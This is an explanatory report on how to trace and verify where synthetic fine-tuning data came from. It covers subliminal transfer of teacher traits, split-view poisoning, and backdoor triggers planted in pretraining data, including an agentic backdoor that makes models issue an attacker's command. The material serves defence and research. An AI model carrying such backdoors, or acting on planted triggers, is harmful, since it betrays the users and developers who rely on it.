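Sampling settings control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. At a low temperature, for example, it picks likely tokens more often. These settings can affect how strong a hidden signal is. When Zur and colleagues stopped a teacher model that favored owls from using improbable tokens, the transfer of that preference fell by about half. Someone who has the settings and the prompts can also rerun the generation and compare the results.

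A gap in the record may be impossible to fill later. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic Japanese speech data, explains why. Suppose nobody recorded whether a training example came from a certain source. Either way, the example, the list of files, the training run and the trained model are the same, so no method that tries to trace the model's behaviour back to the source can tell the two cases apart. The argument is strongest for single examples. A large dataset may still contain statistical clues to its author, but inferring an author from them is less certain than reading a recorded name.

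A dataset's record of origin should include how the examples were chosen as well as who wrote them, because a selected subset can carry a trait that none of the writers had. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a model scores each pair of answers with and without a system prompt that describes the trait. The score is the amount by which the prompt raises the model's preference for the chosen answer. After an adjustment for length, the highest-scoring pairs become the dataset. A record that listed only who wrote the answers could be accurate and still not reveal the trait, which is described only in the scoring model's prompt.

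The record should also name whoever marked one answer as better than another. It should give the number of rounds of preference training too, because *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* reports that a labelling model's influence sometimes grew from the first round to the second.

Filters are selection rules too, and a model's preferences can affect some more than others. Those preferences have little effect when a program compares final answers with an answer key, but can have a large one when a language model picks the "clearest" of 64 correct solutions. For each step, the record should state how many examples went in, how many came out, and the name and prompt of any model that judged them.

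Publishers often build datasets out of older ones, so the record should list every source dataset and its version. It should also mark each row with its source so that a user can remove one source without discarding the rest. Dates help even when everything else is missing, because a file unchanged since 2020 cannot contain text from a model released in 2024.

For the mathematics company, the record would look like this:

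| Entry | What the company has | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model | "a Qwen model" | Full name, size and version, with an identifier for the exact weights |
| That model's history | Nothing | Its base, and any later fine-tuning with the datasets used |
| Instructions | Nothing | The full system prompt and the wording around each problem |
| Sampling | Nothing | Temperature and other settings, solutions per problem, date of the run |
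| Problems | Nothing | The datasets the problems came from, with versions |
| Filters | Correct final answers only | Origin of the answer key, every other filter in order, and the counts before and after each |
| Selection | Nothing | Who or what chose among the correct solutions, by what rule and with what prompt |
| Older solutions | Nothing | Any existing sets of solutions in the file, and a source label on every row |
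| Files | A download link | A version identifier, a hash of each file and the publisher's signature |

The most urgent entries in the record are the model that generated the data and that model's history, because the company's risk depends mostly on them. Whoever generated the data probably still has the script, which contains most of the other information.

### Checking that the files match the record

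A record may be accurate when published and wrong a year later because the files have changed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Many large image datasets at the time were lists of web addresses with captions. Publishers did not distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user had to download them. If a domain's registration lapsed after the list was published, anyone could buy the domain and put different images at the listed addresses.

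Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and those who trained on it saw different content. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections with hundreds of millions of images, for $60. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had lapsed. They knew of no real attack of this kind.

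Their remedy was a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the publisher lists the hash of every image, a user can discard any image that no longer matches. Two of the ten datasets already included such hashes, and the publishers of six more added them after the team contacted them.

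Strict matching also discards harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with a fresh download in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash, so most of the 1.8 million mismatches were probably harmless. A fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep them, but an attacker can design malicious images that still match.

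Text datasets more often come as complete files, which avoids the problem of lapsed domains. But the publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's account, can still replace a file under the same name. Suppose someone regenerated the 50,000 mathematics solutions using a different teacher. The new solutions would be just as correct and readable as the old ones, so a person who sampled them would see nothing wrong. Comparing hashes would reveal the change, because a hash depends on the exact text rather than its meaning.

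A hash is little use if an attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher holds a secret private key and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one with the public key. A careful release and download would go as follows:

1. The publisher computes the hash of every file and lists the hashes, with the record of origin, in a small document called a manifest.
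2. The publisher signs the manifest with the private key.
3. The company gets the public key from somewhere other than the download page and checks the signature.
4. The company computes the hash of each file it has downloaded and compares it with the manifest.
5. The company stores the manifest with its trained model and sets its training script to request that exact version of the dataset in future.

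The last step is pinning, which means requesting a specific revision of the dataset. On Hugging Face, the largest public host of open models and datasets, every change to a dataset creates a revision with its own identifier. A script that requests the dataset by name alone gets the newest revision, so two training runs a month apart may use different data. Pinning prevents this and takes one line of code. If the publisher provides no hashes or signature, the company can compute its own hashes on the first download. These reveal any later change, but not whether the first copy was sound.

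Keeping a hash for each row is also worthwhile, because when a file's hash changes, the company can tell whether the publisher corrected ten solutions or replaced them all.

These checks can't detect bad content that was already in the dataset when the publisher computed the hashes. Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia, whose articles end up in many training sets through regular snapshots. An attacker who predicts when the snapshot process will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within the hour, but the snapshot will still contain it, and the snapshot's hash will match. The team estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though limits on editing would probably keep the real figure far lower. Publishers have to guard against this before computing the hashes, for instance by copying articles in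 random order or by holding back each snapshot until moderators have reviewed recent edits.

### How little planted text is enough

A model can learn a planted trigger from a very small share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

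Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The gibberish was a convenient test because it is easy to measure, but it is a very simple behaviour. Further training on clean text weakened another of their backdoors, one that made the model switch to German, so it was uncertain whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive all the training that turns a raw model into a product.

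In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from institutions including Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, found that text planted in pretraining data can create a backdoor that survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it planted, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's own request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

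Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests. The attack still had some effect when planted text made up one part in 200,000 of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained a similar amount, about 420,000 tokens, but the two experiments used different behaviours and measures, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

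In fine-tuning, clean data can make a planted rule easier to learn. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes training models to answer a user called Michael in German. Trained only on planted examples, Gemma-3-4b-it needed about 50,000 to learn to do this for Michael and not for others. When the planted examples were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, 500 were enough for Qwen3-8B, but 400 were not. 1,500 planted examples were enough at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples.

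A record should therefore give the number of examples from each source as well as the percentage. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, "less than 1% from other sources" could mean nearly 500. Reading a sample would not help much. If the documents in the largest training set of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,000 tokens, someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a planted one.

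These figures apply to triggers. Hidden signals have needed far more data, usually thousands of examples from a single teacher, and we have less evidence on whether the number of those examples or their share of the dataset matters. When Feng and colleagues diluted answers from a teacher that favoured Reagan, they replaced them with clean ones, so the number and the share fell together. A few hundred rows of unknown origin are therefore mainly a reason to worry about triggers. Hidden signals become a concern when the record doesn't name the main teacher.

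### What audits of public datasets have found

Few public datasets come with a record like the one in the table. The best-known audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections, with legal experts doing part of the work. It found that more than 70% of these datasets' licences were unspecified on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different permitted-use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and many were too permissive.

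Licences have no bearing on hidden signals, but they are the part of the record that people have the strongest legal reason to get right. If even licences are often missing or wrong, there is little reason to expect system prompts to be recorded accurately. But Mahari and colleagues reduced the share of datasets with unspecified licences to 30% by searching papers and code repositories by hand, so much of the missing information existed outside the download page.

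They also marked which collections contained model-written text and which contained output from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's terms may restrict commercial use of it. Someone who used a company's model in breach of its terms has a reason not to name the model. Mahari and colleagues mention other disincentives, including the effort of tracing sources and the growing number of copyright lawsuits.

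A newer audit, *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), examined how datasets absorb one another. Language-model agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts behind 83 popular fine-tuning datasets, then the documentation of each source they found, and so on. The search led to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Math datasets had the deepest ancestry, sitting an average of 2.92 links down the chain, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose ones. The company should therefore expect its math problems, and perhaps some of their solutions, to have passed through several earlier datasets.

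Some datasets clearly inherited data by accident. Almost half the rows in open-instruct-v1 duplicated other rows because its makers had included the same source more than once. Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a benchmark for testing models, because it drew on older datasets that contained them. Its makers had never added Omni-Math itself. Solutions written by an unnamed teacher model could spread in the same way, without publishers knowing they are passing them on.

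Li and colleagues probably missed some connections because their agents could follow only links that someone had written down. The agents can also make mistakes, so people reviewed the low-confidence findings.

Tracing a teacher model's history requires records for models as well as datasets, and the model records are no better. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Only 39% named any training dataset in a form that software could read. On average, the models had 19.5% of the recommended documentation about matters such as training data, limitations and safety. Their overall completeness score was much higher, at 54 out of 100, mostly because it also counts basic entries such as the model's name, which are nearly always present. A developer who sees such a score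 should check what it counts. Some models may also have fuller descriptions in ordinary prose, which the software would have missed.

### Metadata standards

Several organisations are trying to make these records uniform and machine-readable. The most widely used format is Croissant, from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) describes version 1.1, which can record nearly everything in the company's table. A publisher can record the origin of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, and name the person or software responsible. One example in the specification attributes a column of labels to a program called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2".

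But almost all of this is optional. The required entries include a name, description, licence, creator and publication date. MLCommons strongly recommends SHA-256 hashes for datasets with version numbers, but advises against them for files that are still changing. So a publisher can produce a valid Croissant file for the mathematics dataset without mentioning that a model wrote the data.

The number of datasets with Croissant files is a poor measure of how much people know about where the data came from. MLCommons (2026) put the number at 700,000, and the Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. According to *CroissantMiner* (2026), Hugging Face creates these files automatically by inspecting the data for column names and types. Software cannot work out the rest of the record by inspecting the data. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that computes hashes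 and file structure automatically but relies on the user for the description, creator and licence. The user would also have to supply a teacher model's system prompt.

Common Crawl has also adopted Croissant 1.1, which helps a developer establish which crawl a page came from and how Common Crawl processed it. It cannot identify the model that generated a page if the page's publisher never disclosed it.

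The machine-learning conference NeurIPS goes further than the standard by requiring additional Croissant entries for all new datasets in its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Authors must state whether the data includes synthetic content, list the datasets it derives from and describe how they collected and processed it. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, leaving these entries out can be grounds for rejection.

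The guidelines are less firm about the generating model. They require a yes-or-no answer on synthetic data, but authors are only "encouraged" to describe how they made it. Elsewhere, they ask authors to document the prompts "or the synthetic data generator used". The form that authors fill in, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, asks more specifically for the model's name and version and the prompting strategy. That covers much of the company's table, but not the model's base, its earlier fine-tuning or the sampling settings. The rules also apply only to datasets submitted to one track of one conference, and a form can check only that authors gave an answer, not whether it is true.

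SPDX, a standard that began as a way to list software components, now has a profile for datasets. According to SPDX's *Dataset*, the profile covers how people prepared the data, its characteristics and how to access it. Conforming to the profile requires a statement of the licence, but there is no dedicated entry for the model that generated the data. A publisher would have to name the model in a general description, where software is unlikely to find it.

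OASIS, an international standards body, is writing a data provenance standard through a committee with chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. The committee's first draft, Data Provenance Metadata 1.0, is dated May 7, 2026, and went out for public review that month. The committee wants the format to work across platforms and legal systems, but dataset publishers don't have to follow a draft.

### Official guidance and disclosure laws

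Government advice on AI data security covers integrity more fully than authorship. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance called *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to keep a signed log of where data came from, verify hashes when storing and moving it, and digitally sign changes. They also discuss split-view poisoning and recommend that curators publish hashes of the content behind their links.

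The guidance is voluntary and appeared two months before Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning. The agencies were mainly concerned with data that is inaccurate or maliciously altered. Correct solutions from a teacher model with an unnoticed flaw fit neither description. An organisation could follow all of the advice without asking which model wrote its data.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required a company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template from the European Commission. In the template's section on synthetic data, the company names the models that generated data it produced itself or had others produce on its behalf. If it trains on someone else's public dataset, it may have to name the dataset, but it does not have to find out which model generated it.

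The duty also falls on model providers, not dataset publishers, so the mathematics dataset needs no summary of its own. A summary from Alibaba could still show the company which models supplied training data for the teacher. But the Act gives providers until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the dates of collection and any cleaning or processing. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, but not which model they used. The law counts substantial fine-tuning as development, so the company may also have to post a summary if it offers its mathematics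 tutor to the public in California, though it could comply without knowing which model was the teacher.

As of late 2026, a developer cannot rely on any of these rules to supply the most important entry in the table, so asking the publisher directly is still the best way to get it.

### What a complete record leaves open

Suppose the publisher of the mathematics dataset answers every question. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the publisher had fine-tuned on 8,000 tutoring conversations to make its explanations friendlier. The publisher ran it without a system prompt at a temperature of 0.7, generated four solutions to each problem, and kept the first correct one. The signature is valid and all the hashes match.

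The company now knows its exposure is high, because the teacher and student share a base model. It does not know whether the tutoring conversations also taught the teacher to praise wrong answers. The publisher may not know either, because it tested the teacher only on mathematics. Even an honest publisher can record only what it has noticed, and a signature proves who signed the record without proving that the record is accurate.

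Even a fact that points to the problem may look harmless. For the reasoning experiment of Cloud and colleagues, a complete record would have listed the teacher as a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code. A reader who did not know that such training makes models misaligned in other ways might have expected bad code at worst, and would have seen no reason to reject the teacher's correct solutions to mathematics problems.

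## Identifying the model behind a dataset with no record

If the publisher of the mathematics solutions never replies, the company can still examine the text. Language models write differently enough that it is often possible to tell which one produced a text. Several methods can pick the most likely model from a list of candidates. They work less well when someone has rewritten the text, and they can give misleading results when the true source is not on the list.

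### Classifiers that recognise a model's style

The simplest method is to collect text from each candidate model and train a classifier to tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Word choice provided much of the evidence, since accuracy was still 89% after they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words.

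Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. This figure is more relevant to the company, which already knows that a Qwen model wrote its solutions. Sampling settings left almost no trace. A classifier distinguished two settings of the same Llama model with at most 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so the company has little chance of recovering the temperature from the text.

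Paraphrasing changes a model's traces more than it erases them. Sun and colleagues' classifier still reached 91.4% accuracy after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased every answer. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested a classifier on seven models' writing about financial risk. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 53.1% after paraphrasing, and to 29.0% after a model rewrote the text in the style of company filings. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on paraphrased text, whereas Armstrong's was trained only on originals. When Armstrong trained a classifier on examples of the same kinds of rewriting, accuracy rose above 99%. But someone with an anonymous file rarely knows what kind of rewriting to train for.

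How easily a model can be identified also depends on the writing task. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on eight models from different families, so guessing would score 12.5%. Accuracy was 81.4% on the original answers, 71.9% after a full paraphrase, and 55.9% when formatting, punctuation and capital letters were also removed. On prompts from a source the classifier had not trained on, it reached 95% for arguments and advice but only 36% for rewriting a given text, which leaves a model fewer choices. The model behind rephrased web text such as FinePhrase would be hard to recognise for the same reason. School mathematics also limits what a model can write, though probably less severely.

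The company can avoid much of this uncertainty by building its own test. It can download each likely Qwen version, have each one solve the problems in the dataset, and train a classifier to identify which version wrote each solution. The classifier's accuracy on held-out solutions will show how well the method works on this kind of text.

### Scoring text under candidate models

A second method compares how probable the text is under each candidate. For a text of n tokens, the average score under candidate k is

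s(k) = (1/n) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens, candidate k)

For open models, the company can directly compute the probability each model assigns to the data. The model with the highest probability isn't always the author, because a stronger model may assign a higher probability to almost any correct solution than a weaker one does. Closed models need stand-ins because outsiders can't see their probabilities. *kNNProxy* (2026) describes building a stand-in for each of four older models and choosing the model whose stand-in gave the highest likelihood. This choice was right 84% of the time.

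Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a separate LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-7B for each of five model families, so that each adapter made its own family's text more probable. They then compared the adapters token by token, limiting each token's influence so that a few odd words could not decide the result. Accuracy was 99.7% under familiar conditions and 98.0% on new subjects. It fell to 84.3% for model versions missing from the training data, and to 74.3% when both the version and the subject were new. A classifier may therefore misjudge datasets generated by models released after it was trained.

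A larger problem is that a student model, trained on a teacher model's text, takes on the teacher's style. Ko and colleagues tested six students whose developers had named the teacher, and in every case attributed most of the student's texts to the teacher's family. Two of the students had GPT teachers but were built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the method attributed both to GPT. Such an attribution misleads developers worried about hidden signals, because exposure depends mainly on whether their model shares a base with the model that wrote the data. If the Qwen3-8B student wrote a dataset, a developer fine-tuning Qwen3-8B would be highly exposed, but an attribution to GPT would suggest little exposure.

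*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether one model descends from a particular open model. Models tend to retain data from late in training better than data from early on. If a suspect model's probabilities for the original model's training examples correlate with the order in which the original was trained on them, the suspect probably descends from it. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two models were unrelated. But these results came from querying the models, and the company has only text. It also lacks Qwen's training order, which Alibaba has not published.

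### Detecting machine-written text in general

When a publisher describes a dataset as human-written, a simpler question is whether any model wrote part of it. General detectors are meant to answer this. Some are classifiers trained on human and machine text. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, need no such training and measure how predictable the text is to a language model.

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of text that came straight from a model, while wrongly flagging 1% of human text. They caught only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Results also vary with the model that wrote the text. When Ko and colleagues ran the same two detectors on text from five recent model families, the detectors ranked a machine-written text as more suspicious than a human one only 66% and 71% of the time.

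Commercial detectors have done better in some tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine texts, but 200 correct human verdicts are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. The false-positive rate also depends on the threshold. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI use. Using two detectors gives limited protection. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores on recent text fell from 0.74 to 0.19 after a tool for disguising machine writing had processed the text.

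Even a good detector produces many false alarms when machine text is rare. If 500 of 10,000 documents (5%) are machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of them flags 475. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,500 human documents, that adds 190 flags, so only about 71% of the 665 flags are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of machine text, and with a detector that catches only 31%, the best rate above for rewritten human text.

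| Machine-written share | Flags that are right, if 95% caught | Flags that are right, if 31% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 14% |
| 5% | 71% | 45% |
| 10% | 84% | 63% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

### Pooling evidence across a dataset

The same detector is much more informative about the dataset as a whole. If α is the machine-written share, the detector should flag a fraction f = 0.95α + 0.02(1 − α) of the documents, so α = (f − 0.02)/0.93. With 665 flags in 10,000 documents, the estimate is 5%, with a sampling error of about ±0.5 percentage points. This method doesn't require knowing which flags are right, but it depends on the assumed error rates. If the detector really flags 4% of human documents, the estimate falls to 2.9%.

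*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) describes a method that skips verdicts on individual documents. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies it to papers and peer reviews. The method estimates how probable each sentence x is in human text, P(x), and in model-written text, Q(x), from the frequencies of words. It then finds the α that maximises

Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

Each sentence carries little evidence, but thousands together can show how much of the text came from models.

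Pooling works best when one source wrote everything, as seems likely for the mathematics solutions. Suppose a classifier comparing two Qwen versions is right on only 60% of solutions. Given 100 independent solutions from the same version, the chance that it doesn't pick the correct version for most of them is about 3%. With 1,000 solutions, the chance is about one in ten billion.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent, and real errors often aren't. Armstrong let a classifier decline to answer when it was uncertain. After the style rewriting, it still gave a single wrong answer for 41% of texts on average, and for 86% of texts from the worst-affected model. Pooling such results would make the wrong author look almost certain.

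The company should check how its classifier behaves on solutions from a model it has deliberately left off the list of candidates. Ko and colleagues counted the texts that none of their adapters explained better than the unmodified Qwen model did. These made up 68% and 75% of the texts from two models with no reported link to the candidate families, but at most 30% of those from the six distilled models. The company should also analyse the file in parts, because different parts of a merged dataset can have different authors.

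### Watermarks and the traces they leave

The patterns described so far are side effects of how a model writes. A watermark is a pattern that a developer adds deliberately so that anyone with a secret key can recognise the model's text. Most of the experiments in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) use a version in which software combines the key with the last two tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list", then raises the probability of those tokens. The list changes at every step, so readers don't notice the watermark.

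Someone with the key can detect the watermark by recreating each list and counting the green tokens. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 100 is too high to be plausibly due to chance.

Newer watermarks leave each token's probability unchanged on average and use the key only to replace the random numbers that choose among tokens. Google uses such a method, SynthID, in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. These watermarks work only where the model has more than one plausible next token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows for a related method that the expected evidence grows with the model's uncertainty about its next token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one sensible continuation, so the watermark has nothing to influence.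 Mathematics solutions therefore carry less of a watermark than essays of the same length.

Since August 2026, the EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content, with a transition period for older systems. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, watermarking now covers recent Claude models and several older ones, but only selected organisations can use the detector. A positive result suggests that Claude processed the text, perhaps only to translate it. The detector can also miss Claude's text if it is too short, too heavily edited or older than the watermark. Watermarks are unlikely to help with the company's dataset, because anyone who runs an open model such as Qwen controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out.

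Watermarks also leave traces in models trained on marked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 watermarked pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures of these and unmarked pairs in various proportions. They ran new watermarked text through the fine-tuned model and counted how often it predicted "green" tokens, the ones the watermark favors. When 5% of the training text was watermarked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵, even though the test used none of the training examples. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it.

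The student and teacher had different base models, which would have blocked most of a hidden signal like the one in the owl numbers. A watermark can still pass between different base models because the student only has to learn which tokens tend to follow which others, and that pattern is in the text itself.

Tests that use only the student's written output are weaker. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students on watermarked mathematical reasoning. They calculated how each student's answers would change the weights of a separate small model, and compared these changes with those caused by the teacher's text under the true key and 999 decoy keys. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of students, compared with 29% for the 2024 test. When the watermark's pattern depended on three preceding tokens instead of one, the figures were 45% and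 1.3%. In the three-token setting, their method did no better than chance if 10% or less of the training data was watermarked. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that students acquired a watermark from numerical scores alone, without the teacher's text.

### Archives from before late 2022

If developers cannot identify the author of a dataset, they can fall back on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers often do this. Armstrong, for example, used company filings from 2019 or earlier as the human comparison text. The earlier cut-off is safer because language models existed before ChatGPT, as the admissions-essay study notes. Still, some GPT-2 output in a 2021 archive is a small concern for someone fine-tuning Qwen2.5, since the two models do not share a base model.

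An old archive contains nothing about later events, laws or software. It also has few examples in the format that developers now want. For example, a mathematics forum archive from 2019 has plenty of correct answers, but many are brief hints rather than complete solutions.

The date must show when the current text was written, and often it does not. Someone may have used a chatbot in 2024 to rewrite a forum answer from 2016, while the page still shows the original date. A site that reposts old articles may keep their dates but paraphrase the text to avoid copyright claims. The safest choice is a complete copy saved before the cut-off, with a hash from that time to show that nobody has changed it since. A fresh crawl of old pages gives much less assurance.

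### Why knowing the author is not enough

If the company's classifier attributes the solutions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and pooling makes the result convincing, that points to high exposure. It doesn't show whether the solutions carry an unwanted trait, because even a perfect classifier would have attributed the owl dataset and its control to the same model.

Attribution may not reveal light fine-tuning either. Modarres and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on mathematics and applied them at different strengths. Stronger adapters made the model's text easier to distinguish from the base model's, but for Llama, neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable. If a teacher model acquired an unwanted behaviour in a short round of fine-tuning, its text could still look much like the original model's.

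The attribution does help the company choose which tests to run. It can have an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve the same problems to produce a matched control dataset. If the evidence had pointed to a model with an unrelated base, the company could have worried less about hidden signals and concentrated on visible bias, errors and planted triggers.

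## Filtering suspicious examples and what filters miss

A filter checks the examples in a dataset and discards those that fail. The mathematics company has good reason to suspect that a relative of its own model wrote its 50,000 solutions. Filtering would be the easiest response, because it keeps most of the data and leaves the training unchanged. Filters work well on content that a careful reader would object to, but they often fail to stop a student model from acquiring its teacher's dispositions. Subliminal learning is one of several possible reasons.

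### What each kind of filter can see

The simplest filters are keyword rules, which discard every example that contains a term from a list. They can scan billions of documents with little compute. But they ignore context, so a rule against "virus" also removes advice on computer security. They also miss harmful text that contains none of the listed terms.

A language model acting as a judge scores each example using instructions such as "rate the negative emotion in this answer from 0 to 10". It can recognise a paraphrase or a politely worded threat. Running a large model over every example is expensive, so developers often train a small classifier to do the same job, or use keywords to decide which examples need a closer look. The judge scores only what its instructions describe, and it may give a borderline example different scores on different runs.

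Outlier detection looks for unusual examples without needing a description of the unwanted content. Software turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then looks for points far from the rest. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried four such methods in *Phantom Transfer*. Activation Clustering divides the points into groups and looks for a suspicious group. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the points vary most and flags those farthest along it, and SPECTRE is a more robust version of the same idea. Isolation Forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the others.

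All four methods depend on most of the dataset being clean. A few hundred planted rows about bank accounts would stand out among 50,000 mathematics solutions, but a habit shared by all 50,000 solutions would not.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked best at keeping unwanted knowledge out of models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. A language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The strict filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept nearly half of them.

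When the filtered models judged each possible answer to a biology question separately, they did no better than guessing. On tests of unrelated knowledge, they matched the unfiltered model. The team then trained them on the missing material, and they remained substantially resistant to learning it even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but it didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt.

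Later work made filtering more precise by removing only the relevant tokens instead of discarding whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two methods by filtering out medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, a developer using unfiltered text could have matched the medical ability left after document filtering with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the ability left after token filtering with a 7,000th. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

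These results depend on finding most of the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says filtering fails when developers identify only half of the harmful examples. Rathi and Radford, however, found that even a poor classifier can work if it removes text more aggressively and the training run is large enough.

The missing text may explain only part of the difference in resistance to retraining that O'Brien and colleagues measured. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models that rearranged some attention weights without changing the model's outputs. This reversed which of two models relearned the material more slowly.

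According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that token filtering suppresses knowledge less well when it starts later in training. A company that downloads a finished model can't undo what it has already learned.

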